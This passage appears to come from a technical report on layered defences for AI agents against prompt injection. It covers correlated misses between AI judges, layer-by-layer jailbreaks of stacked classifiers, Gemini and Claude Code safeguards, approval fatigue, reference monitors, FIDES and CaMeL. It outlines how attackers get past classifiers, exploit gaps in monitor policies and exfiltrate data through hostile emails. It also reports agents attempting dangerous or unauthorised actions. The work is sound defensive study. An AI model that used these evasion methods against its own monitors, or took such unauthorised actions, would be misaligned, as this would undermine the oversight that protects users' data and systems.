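Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a control should have blocked. Two language models from Anthropic judged the actions, and each missed 10.5 percent of those 560. If their misses were independent, both models would have missed the same action in 1.1 percent of cases, but this happened in 5.2 percent. About half of the actions that got past one judge also got past the other.

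Pairing one of the judges with a list of 174 text patterns worked much better. The list missed 13.4 percent by itself, and the pair missed 1.3 percent, close to the predicted 1.4. Using judges from different companies did not clearly help. A DeepSeek judge shared nearly as many misses with the other judges as Anthropic's models shared with one another.

A layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. When Yang extended the patterns to cover more cloud services, the patterns alone missed fewer dangerous actions, but a stack of three judges plus the patterns missed as many as before, because the judges had already caught everything the new patterns caught.

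Nobody in this test tried to get past both layers. Yang calls the pattern list deterministic because it always produces the same result for the same text, but it missed 52.9 percent of the dangerous actions in one set of cloud and infrastructure actions. An attacker who could read the patterns could also write an action that matches none of them.

### Beating the layers one at a time

Even independent layers give much less protection if the attacker can tell which one blocked an attempt. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed has to get past the filter and the checker at once, which takes 10,000 attempts on average. If the refusal reveals which layer blocked the message, the attacker can find wording that gets past the filter, then keep that wording and vary the rest of the message until it also gets past the checker. This takes about 100 attempts on average for each layer, or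 200 in total.

The figure of 200 assumes that the attacker can change one part of the message without spoiling the other. Real attackers can do this only partly.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested this approach on a language model, using one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. They set the classifiers strictly enough to refuse 15 percent of harmless requests. The best ordinary jailbreak, with 40 rewordings of each request, got no fully harmful answers to a set of clearly dangerous requests. An attack that targeted each component separately and combined the results succeeded on 71 percent of them. The combined attack was still less effective than the ordinary jailbreak was against the model without classifiers, which shows that the parts of the attack interfered with each other.

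In that test, the researchers could see which component had refused. They also developed an attack using different classifiers that they ran themselves, and it succeeded against the target on 33 percent of the requests. To save time, they picked the best candidates by checking them against the target's individual classifiers, so an outsider without that access might do somewhat worse.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike. They also recommend running every layer even after an early one has flagged a request, because a faster refusal reveals which layer blocked it. In 2025, Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and attackers could work it out for GPT-5. Attackers can still practice on similar classifiers when this information is hidden, so McKenzie and colleagues also advise developers to build safeguards from models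 that differ from publicly available ones.

### Testing whether the layers are independent

An operator can test for shared weaknesses by running the checker only on attacks that got past the filter. If the filter misses 1 percent, 10,000 varied attacks leave about 100 for this test. If the checker misses one of them, multiplying the two controls' miss rates gives roughly the right answer. If it misses 50, the pair misses 0.5 percent of all the attacks. If it misses none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 percent for the checker and 0.03 percent for the pair, which is still three times the hoped-for 0.01 percent.

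The tester should also send the same attacks to the model with no safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack prompts through seven safeguards one at a time, and four of the seven each left the model's response unchanged in at least 770 cases. Two safeguards that do nothing will always fail together, and comparing their results with the unprotected model's shows when this is happening.

These tests still use attacks written for one layer or for none, so the next step is to attack the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this on Vicuna-7B, a small, old model. They first counted the harmful requests that had beaten each of six safeguards separately, and calculated that 47 percent would get past all six. When they attacked the assembled stack, 57 percent got through. The best single safeguard let through 65 percent, so the stack delivered less than half of the expected improvement. They also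 assembled four pairs of safeguards, and none of the pairs was better than its stronger safeguard alone.

Adding a seventh safeguard, a large classifier, reduced the breach rate to 2 percent. The classifier alone allowed only 3 percent, so it provided nearly all the protection. Against another kind of attack, it let through 19 percent.

Combining safeguards also increases the number of harmless requests refused by mistake. Separate tests suggested that the seven safeguards would together refuse 60 percent of a set of harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The combined safeguards refused 83 percent. The additional 23 percentage points were requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards alter the prompt, which changes what the later ones receive.

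A stack of controls can also do well against attacks aimed at one of those controls and worse against other attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that a detector missed 20 attacks designed for it, while the full stack caught all 20. The same stack caught only 22 of 30 hostile instructions that the testers had paraphrased and placed in long business documents.

A tester can attack the stack twice with the same budget, once knowing which layer refused each attempt and once seeing only identical refusals. The difference in results shows how much hiding this information helps the operator. Developers can still record the refusing layer in private logs, since they need it to investigate false alarms.

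### Google's layers around Gemini

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes what happens when a user asks Gemini, its AI assistant, about emails or files. A hostile email must first pass Gmail's ordinary filters, which according to Google block more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. Classifiers trained on known attacks then check the material Gemini is about to use for hidden instructions. They can remove a bad item, block the whole response or let everything through.

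The software then surrounds the remaining text with reminders to do the user's task and ignore instructions in the content, before Gemini reads it. Google has also trained Gemini on attacks, a process it calls model hardening. The classifiers, reminders and hardened model are all probabilistic controls.

After Gemini writes an answer, other software applies a deterministic control that blocks images from outside addresses, because loading one can send private data to whoever runs the address. The software also removes links that Google's list of unsafe sites marks as suspicious, but this can miss new sites. Gemini asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events. Users get a notification when a defence stops an attack, which helps them recognise later ones.

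*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) also describes rules about which tools Gemini may use one after another. It classes these rules as deterministic controls, along with link cleaning and user confirmation. Google can change these controls through simple settings, which is faster than retraining a classifier when someone discovers a new attack.

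Neither article gives a breach rate for the full stack, but Google measured one combination in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The test used an adaptive attack that tried to steal a passport number through a calendar tool. The attack succeeded 94.6 percent of the time against the hardened Gemini 2.5 alone, 10.8 percent against the older Gemini 2.0 with a warning not to reveal private information, and 6.2 percent against Gemini 2.5 with the warning.

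Multiplying the two separate rates gives 10.2 percent, so the combination did better than it would have if the two effects were independent. This may be because the warning works better on the newer model, but Google reports the warning's separate effect only on the older one. The warning also interferes when a user does want Gemini to share private information.

### A stack that checks an agent's actions

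Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that replaces most requests for the user's approval with automatic checks. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one detector scans the webpages, files and other tool results the agent reads and adds a warning if it finds a likely injection. A classifier then examines risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the material the agent has read or the agent's explanations.

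This separation is a sensible way to reduce weaknesses that the controls share. In Willison's example from 2022, one hostile text contained instructions for both the assistant and its injection detector. Text on a webpage cannot instruct auto mode's action classifier directly, though it can still influence the actions the agent proposes.

The classifier let through 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions while trying to be helpful. It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The agent stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, which limits repeated attempts.

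Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of the whole stack by the company Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts in 72 scenarios succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the extra checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models had succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time, or about 2 in 2,160. The attackers had also tuned their texts against an older model. The extra checks therefore had very little to stop, and the test cannot show how they would handle an attack that beats the model.

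Adding OpenAI's automatic reviewer to GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the success rate of attacks from 19.03 percent without checks to 5.83 percent. If the same attacks beat the model both times, the reviewer let through about 31 percent of them. That is a useful reduction, but a hundredfold improvement would require the reviewer to let through only 1 percent. Anthropic, a competitor, commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

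### Human approval as another layer

Human approval is a probabilistic control with its own *p*, because people sometimes approve dangerous actions. Google classifies user confirmation as deterministic because the software always prompts the user, but the prompt stops an attack only if the user declines.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission requests, up from 93 percent in the company's earlier article. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a programming task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

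The published counts also show whether auto mode and the testers missed commands independently. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or 5 percent, and 15 percent of the commands it blocked. Adding human review of every command would have reduced the share missed from 11.0 to 10.4 percent, compared with 9.5 percent if the misses had been independent. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so careful developers may do better.

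Refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, a decline called approval fatigue. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves everything without reading is right 999 times out of 1,000 and finishes sooner, and every harmless request strengthens the habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue and should not be taken as growing trust.

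Older research found the same problem outside AI. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies in which few people paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation, and in which people accepted consent forms that looked familiar. Agents make the problem harder because the request may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, someone who approves a routine setup script also approves whatever code has been put inside it.

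Many people eventually turn off permission requests, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the request had not given enough information (some reports involved both).

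People do better in some settings. In a randomised study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions in the ordinary way approved 40 percent of the requests for actions that went beyond their task. Participants who had written their own permission rules approved 67 percent, but this figure covers only the actions that their rules referred to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

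Asking for approval less often may help. In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), the system that asked for more approvals had the worse outcome. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or they may disagree with them more often.

Referring doubtful cases to a person can also make an automatic layer look better than it is. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if every referral counted as a catch and 9.8 percent if none did. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would have approved about 41 of the 47, bringing the miss rate to about 8.7 percent.

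### Whether more AI can secure AI

Google and Anthropic both try to reduce AI security risk gradually and do not expect to eliminate it. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) accepts that no model is completely immune and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Anthropic similarly argues that its classifier can be valuable even if it is imperfect. On this view, a layer that stops half of the remaining attacks is worth having if it costs little and rarely blocks legitimate work.

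Willison objected that attackers can manipulate the AI guard too. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) gives an example with a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding a protective instruction to the prompt lowered the attacker's estimated chance of success within ten attempts only from 99.8 to 99.5 percent. The paper's estimate for a stack of detectors was 86.5 percent, but that depends on how effective the detectors are assumed to be, and an earlier assumption gave 99.8 percent.

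The two positions partly overlap. Google's stack includes fixed rules, and Willison accepted that imperfect filters are good enough for some applications. In practice, Google and Willison disagree about how much an operator should let an agent do when AI layers are the only protection against an attacker causing serious harm.

An experiment could help settle this. Testers would run the same adaptive attacker against a bare model, then against the model with one AI layer, then with two, and count the attempts before the first breach in each case. If the typical count rose from 100 to 10,000 and then to a million, AI layers would be multiplying the attacker's work, as their supporters hope. If it rose from 100 to 200 and then to 300, each layer would be adding little. The testers would then repeat the experiment with a more capable attacking model, since a gain that disappeared against a better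 attacker would support Willison.

Gavish describes a related test that Google already runs, which simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with each defence switched on and off. The simulations use a prepared set of attack data, and he reports no results in his article.

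## Enforcing limits outside the model

Google's classifiers and Anthropic's action checker make an agent less likely to carry out an attacker's instructions. An engineer can also assume that the model will sometimes follow them, and write ordinary code that limits which actions it can take. The email assistant may still follow instructions in a hostile email, but the code blocks it from sending the passport number.

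Limits can be enforced outside the model because a language model cannot send an email by itself. It writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The application around the model then either runs the call or refuses it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

A reference monitor is a small program that checks every proposed action against a policy before the action runs. The idea comes from a 1972 study for the US Air Force by J. P. Anderson (not Ross Anderson). *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for a reference monitor: every action must pass through it, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

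### One hostile email, step by step

Suppose the user mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation and now asks the assistant to summarise today's emails and send the summary to a manager. Before the assistant opens any mail, the application sets a policy for this task that allows it only to read the inbox and send one message, to the manager's address. The model must have no way to change the policy. *Agenra* (2026), for example, describes a design in which the agent can propose calls but cannot alter the rules or issue approvals.

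The assistant then reads the inbox, where one email contains an instruction to send the passport number to an outside address. The model follows the instruction and writes a tool call containing the attacker's address and the passport number. The monitor compares the address with the manager's, finds that they differ, and returns an error without running the email tool. The model can then go back to the summary, which the monitor will let through.

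The monitor would block this call every time, even if nobody recognised the email as hostile and the model obeyed every injected instruction it read. Repeatedly rewording the email would not help the attacker, because the wording does not affect the address check.

The mail server's permissions would not have stopped the theft, because the assistant uses the user's login and the user may write to anyone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. The monitor's policy therefore has to be narrower than the user's permissions and fit the task.

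The attacker can still look for another way to get the data out. For instance, if the application loads images from outside addresses without going through the monitor, the passport number can leave that way, and the check on email addresses won't stop it. The attacker can also leave the passport number alone and tell the assistant to write a false summary. The monitor allows that message because it goes to the right person.

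### Taking away one of three capabilities

An engineer can rule out some attacks without examining individual calls. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to communicate externally. If the agent lacks any one of these, the theft fails because the agent has no private data to reveal, never reads the attacker's text, or cannot send the data out. However, an agent that reads only trusted text can still send private data to the wrong person by mistake.

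A single tool can provide all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It could read public problem reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes containing what it had read. He notes that vendors usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the outgoing channel. But users can recreate the combination by connecting tools from different vendors, and no vendor can prevent that.

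Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this observation into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things. If a hostile email makes an agent delete a company's files, no data is stolen, so the attack falls outside the trifecta, but the Rule of Two covers it.

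Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. In the first, the assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. This fails if someone takes over a friend's account or the friend forwards hostile text. In the second, the assistant could work without private data, but an assistant that cannot see the user's inbox is of little use. In the third, the assistant reads everything but sends a new message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

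A fixed list of recipients is a deterministic control, while a person checking drafts is a probabilistic one. Meta also relies on human approval when a task needs all three properties, and acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly. An operator who meets the Rule of Two through approval prompts alone may therefore be much less protected than one who uses a recipient list.

An agent can sometimes change its combination during a session. Meta describes one that first uses the internet without private data, then gets access to internal systems after the software has permanently switched off its outside communication. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a mathematical study of agents and monitors, concludes that the limits must be in place before the first untrusted read, because an attacker may control the next call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026)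 gives a related formal model, which includes a monitor that removes certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text.

### Tracking where data came from

Many useful tasks, such as summarising emails and sending the summary to a manager, need all three capabilities. Information-flow control lets the agent keep them but restricts which data may influence which action. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that uses labels to enforce these restrictions.

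Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, then only Ben and Carl may read a summary of the two.

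Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. One policy lets a consequential action run only if the decision to call the tool and all the inputs are trusted. Another lets a message go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. In the passport example, both policies block the attacker's call, because the model wrote the call after reading an outside email, which makes it untrusted, and the attacker is not authorised to read the passport number.

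In an ordinary agent, the first policy would also block the legitimate summary. Once the model has read an outside email, the software has to treat everything the model writes as untrusted, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced its answer.

FIDES avoids this by keeping the email away from the main model. It stores the text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and puts a summary in another variable. The main model then has the software send the contents of that second variable to the manager, without seeing them. The decision to send and the address both came from the user's request, so they are trusted, and the policy can allow untrusted text in the body. Willison had proposed this use of two models in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern.

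For some tasks the main model has to know what an email contains. A user might ask the assistant to check for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. Costa and colleagues let the second model answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't use it to pass an instruction to the main model. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and participants into a variable for the calendar tool.

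Costa and colleagues tested these ideas with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Without policy checks, an ordinary agent carried out the attacker's goal 152 times and FIDES did so 21 times. With the checks on, neither did. The variables alone were not enough because the main model could still open them.

AgentDojo's automatic grading still counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after reading the records. They reclassified cases such as messages that the policy allowed and attacks that only altered some text. Their count of zero successful attacks therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though some may still have had an effect.

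The checks also blocked a lot of honest work. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding the checks to the ordinary agent cut average completion across the four columns from 84 percent to 42 percent, and FIDES recovered only 8 points of the loss. Part of the loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to forbid. The rest is largely due to GPT-4o, now an old model, which confused variable names and made needless calls. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel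 tasks.

FIDES also leaves a small leak. Someone who can see which tools the agent uses may infer something about the data that led it to use them. Costa and colleagues thought closing this leak would be too restrictive, because it would mean banning nearly every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Another method is to have the model choose all its actions before it sees any untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The model plans to read the calendar and then write an email to John Doe's address, and the software runs only those two steps. A hostile calendar entry cannot add another step or change the address, but it can change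 what the email says.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea with CaMeL, a system that fixes the plan and also tracks the data. A model writes a short program from the user's request alone. A restricted interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line, calling the tools and sending untrusted text to a separate model for processing. The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks those records before each tool call.

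According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It also processed 2.8 times as much input text as the undefended agent and wrote 2.7 times as much output. They report the 77 percent for OpenAI's o3 model under attack, so it cannot be compared with the figures for FIDES in the table, which come from an older model with no attack under way.

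Fixed plans suit tasks whose steps are known in advance. When the right action depends on what an email says, CaMeL may have to ask the user to approve the action, which brings back the weaknesses of human approval. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two ways of leaking information from the system, one of which uses an error that the attacker triggers.

A narrow product can restrict its model more than a fixed plan does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer service chatbot whose model only picks from a list of prepared actions, such as giving the customer a link to their last order. The model never reads the results, so hostile text in them cannot influence it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think reliable guarantees are unlikely for agents that are built on current language models and meant to do almost anything, so a developer who wants guarantees has to decide what the agent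 will not do.

### How much a monitor stops

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, by Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, compares monitors of increasing strictness. The weakest checks only whether the task permits the tool. Two others also check the inputs, one with simple rules and the other with hardened rules. The strictest allows only what the user's request requires, down to the specific recipient or file, and stops confidential data from leaving.

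The researchers first tested the monitors without a language model. They sent each monitor 33 versions of harmful tool calls, many of which disguised a forbidden input, for example by adding a second recipient alongside a permitted one. The tool check let through 27 of the 33, the simple rules 18, the hardened rules 6 and the strictest monitor 1.

Two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, then worked through 13 tasks with hostile instructions in the data. Each defence faced 156 attacks per model. The table shows how often the model proposed the attacker's action and how often that action ran, in percent.

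| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: ran | 7B: proposed | 7B: ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 66 | 86 | 86 |
| Tool check | 63 | 42 | 88 | 67 |
| Simple input rules | 67 | 10 | 81 | 21 |
| Hardened input rules | 67 | 9 | 81 | 22 |
| Strictest monitor | 64 | 1.3 | 84 | 7.7 |
| Marked text and an AI detector, no monitor | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Behind the strictest monitor, the models still proposed the attacker's action most of the time, but it seldom ran. Attacks succeeded 2 times against the smaller model and 12 times against the larger, all in one task. That task required the agent to write a report on a pressure reading, which the monitor permitted, and the attacker wanted the report to be false. The 156 attacks were split evenly across 13 tasks, 12 per task, so the larger model wrote the false report every time.

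Aljumaily and colleagues estimate a success rate of 8 percent after ten attempts, the same as after one. If each attempt had an independent 7.7 percent chance, at least one of ten would succeed 55 percent of the time, so the 7.7 percent result does not behave like *p*.

The monitor also prevented accidents. The smaller model often made unauthorised calls even when nobody was attacking it. The strictest monitor blocked these calls, which raised the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 50 to 71 percent.

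These results have important limits. The strictest monitor did well partly because its rules match the list of authorised actions that the researchers used for grading. A real operator has to write the rules without such a list. The models tested are far weaker than current commercial ones, and the attacks were fixed texts, which is why simple and hardened rules look equally good in the table. In a simulation where the attacker could vary the input over up to 25 attempts, the attacker succeeded 85 percent of the time against the simple rules and 31 percent against the hardened ones. A tester should therefore send disguised calls directly to the monitor, as the researchers did with 33 of them, rather than rely on a model to produce them.

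Most of the paper's results on persistent attackers are simulated, and here the simulation understated the strength of AI defences. Under its assumption that they weaken with every attempt, the detector failed 100 percent of the time against a persistent attacker. Aljumaily and colleagues estimate from runs with real models that ten attempts would get past the detector 38 percent of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger. With the larger model, the detector outperformed the strictest monitor, because it caught the hostile text behind the false pressure report. However, nobody optimised an attack against the detector, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that such an attack could succeed far more often.

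The strictest monitor and the detector together stopped every attack on both models. The larger model completed its ordinary tasks as well as before, but the smaller model's completion rate fell from 71 to 44 percent.

### Where human approval fits

Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated a human reviewer paired with a model that obeys every hostile instruction. They assumed that the reviewer catches 90 percent of forbidden actions when fresh, and a smaller share as requests pile up.

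Asking the reviewer about the most dangerous actions made no difference when the strictest monitor was in place, because the monitor had already blocked all the forbidden ones. Review was more useful for permitted actions whose content might be false. When the reviewer checked even minor actions, such as writing a file, after the agent had read untrusted text, the attacker's success rate fell from 23.1 to 8.7 percent. This required about one approval request for every two ordinary tasks.

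With a reviewer and no monitor, the attacker got a severe action approved in every simulated episode. Even a reviewer who never tired approved one in 93 percent of episodes, because the model could keep asking and each request had some chance of approval. When the software denied every request past a fixed limit, severe actions got through in 17 percent of episodes with a limit of one request, 37 percent with a limit of two, and 73 percent with a limit of four.

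The simulation assumes a reviewer far more careful than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands. It therefore probably overstates how much review adds behind a monitor, but a more realistic reviewer would strengthen its conclusion that approval alone is weak.

### Attackers who know the rules

Researchers have tested most of these systems only against fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the twelve defences broken by Nasr and colleagues had done well on the same kind of test. A monitor is probably harder to beat, since the attacker must reach the goal through permitted actions or find a mistake in the rules, but testing against fixed attacks cannot confirm this.

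A small adaptive test targeted Progent, a monitor that enforces rules about which tools an agent may call and with which inputs. In Progent's usual setup, a language model writes those rules and may relax them during the task, so Progent is only as deterministic as that model allows. The attack presented the harmful action as a routine, already approved step to try to get the model to change the rules to allow it.

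Standard attacks succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent and 4.2 percent with it, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. The 2.6 percent figure may be low because the attack was weak, since its friendly wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The agent, which ran on Qwen2.5-7B, completed 45 percent of ordinary tasks under attack without Progent and 27 percent with it. The study is not peer-reviewed, and the company behind it, LaunchSafe, builds its own products on this kind of defence. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well Progent would stop an expert attacker with time to study the rules.

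### Deterministic controls fail too

Monitors are imperfect too, because people write incomplete policies, programmers make mistakes, and permitted actions can carry false content. An operator who replaces a 99 percent filter with a monitor may only be exchanging a known failure rate for an unknown one.

Incomplete policies are probably the most common problem. *Agenra* explains that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. Suppose the policy restricts the assistant's email tool, but its author forgot that the calendar tool can invite outside guests. An attacker can then have the assistant put the passport number in an invitation. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, the average harm done by a fully obedient model rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale when each rule had an 80 percent chance of being present.

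Mistakes in the enforcement code are a second problem. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a monitor that confines file deletions to a permitted folder. Of 83 attempts to delete something outside it, 34 used symbolic links, which look like ordinary files but point somewhere else. A check of the file's path alone would have allowed those 34, but Leong's monitor followed the links and blocked all 83 attempts. A separate set of 473 attacks exposed one programming flaw, which he then fixed. His paper is an independent preprint, and he has withdrawn several claims from its first version. He presents these tests as evidence that the checks work as designed, not as a measure of resistance to an adaptive attacker.

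Correct checks are harder to write for programming agents. Most monitors expect a tool call with clearly named inputs, but these agents run commands whose text may not show which files the commands will touch. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor that watches the requests that running programs make to the operating system and infers whether the programs are reading, copying or uploading data. The paper also uses mathematical proofs to check that the policy's rules have no hidden gaps.

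While it lasts, a missing rule or a programming mistake can be worse than a 1 percent miss rate. An attacker who finds the calendar gap can succeed whenever the model obeys, and the operator may not know about it. But once somebody reports the gap, the operator can add a rule about outside guests that stops the attack however it is worded, and can check the other tools for the same omission. Parameterized queries have the same advantage over filters. The policy for an assistant with a dozen tools may also be short enough for reviewers to examine completely, which was one of Ross Anderson's conditions for overcoming the attacker's advantage.

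False content in permitted actions is different because changing the address check or the file check will not remove it. In Leong's tests, an attacker who could give the agent instructions through an authorised channel got it to delete files inside the permitted folder in 31 of 42 trials, even though the monitor worked correctly each time. The success rate of such an attack depends on how often the model obeys, so the model has a persistent miss rate, like any probabilistic control, and repeated attempts will raise the attacker's chances. The monitor only restricts successful attacks to actions the policy permits.

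Operators can sometimes reduce this remaining risk with a rule about content. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that help maintain industrial machines. The monitor compares the values in a proposed action with a physical model of the machine and rejects those that don't fit the model. Such a check might have caught the false pressure report if the invented reading was physically implausible, but it would miss a plausible one. Most emails and summaries also have no physical model to compare them with.

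## Making a successful attack survivable

Because attackers can misuse permitted actions and find gaps in a monitor's policy, the operator also has to prepare for an attack that succeeds. A breach is survivable if it does limited damage, somebody notices it, and the operator can repair the damage. A company can survive a fraudulent payment of £50, but it cannot make a stolen customer list secret again.

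### What the attacker holds after a breach

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to assume that if a model can call a tool, an attacker using prompt injection can do anything they could do with direct access to that tool. For the email assistant, that means reading the whole mailbox and writing to anyone in the user's name. The passport number may then be a minor loss, since the attacker can also ask other websites to reset the user's passwords and read the emails they send back.

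Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, or the "blast radius". Better models and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but the potential damage grows as people give agents more access.

The same flaw can be more serious when an agent has more authority. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a weakness in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude read the user's email and documents. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high severity, or critical if the user had turned on a setting that lets Claude act without asking.

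David C also describes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can send the user a message but cannot write emails in the user's name, so an assistant handling a stranger's email should be able to show the user a summary but not send anything.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the National Cyber Security Centre and four other agencies co-wrote, tells organisations to work out in advance what could go wrong. It also suggests that they consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value. According to Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of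 efficiency.

### Rating each action

An operator can start by listing everything the agent can do. For each action, they estimate the worst damage it could cause, whether anyone could undo that damage, and how long it would take to notice. They then deal with the worst actions first, by removing the ability, capping it, delaying it, or isolating it.

Suppose a company uses an agent to buy office supplies. The agent reads suppliers' emails and websites, places orders and pays invoices. A first version of the list might look like this.

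| Action | Worst damage | Can the company undo it? | Time to notice | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | Empty bank account | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | Up to a month | Cap and delay |
| Add a payee | Later payments go to a thief | Only before money leaves | Until someone checks the list | Remove |
| Place an order | Unwanted goods | Usually, by returning them | Days | Cap |
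| Read all supplier contracts | Competitors learn the prices | No | Perhaps never | Remove, except for the current order |
| Email a supplier | Private data leaves | No | Perhaps never | Restrict recipients and delay |
| Run a script on a spreadsheet | Lost or altered files | Yes, from a backup | Hours or days | Isolate |

Noticing an attack quickly matters because the attacker can repeat an action. The total loss is roughly the damage per action, multiplied by the number of actions per hour and the hours until somebody stops the agent. If an agent makes ten fraudulent £50 payments every minute, the company loses £30,000 an hour. An action that can lose £5,000 only once and triggers an immediate alert may be less dangerous.

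The names of an agent's tools are a poor guide to what it can do. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* points out that an agent with no tool for running commands may still be able to write files. If another program later runs one of those files, the attacker has still run code. The person making the list should therefore ask what a skilled intruder could do with each tool beyond its intended use.

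### Permissions and credentials

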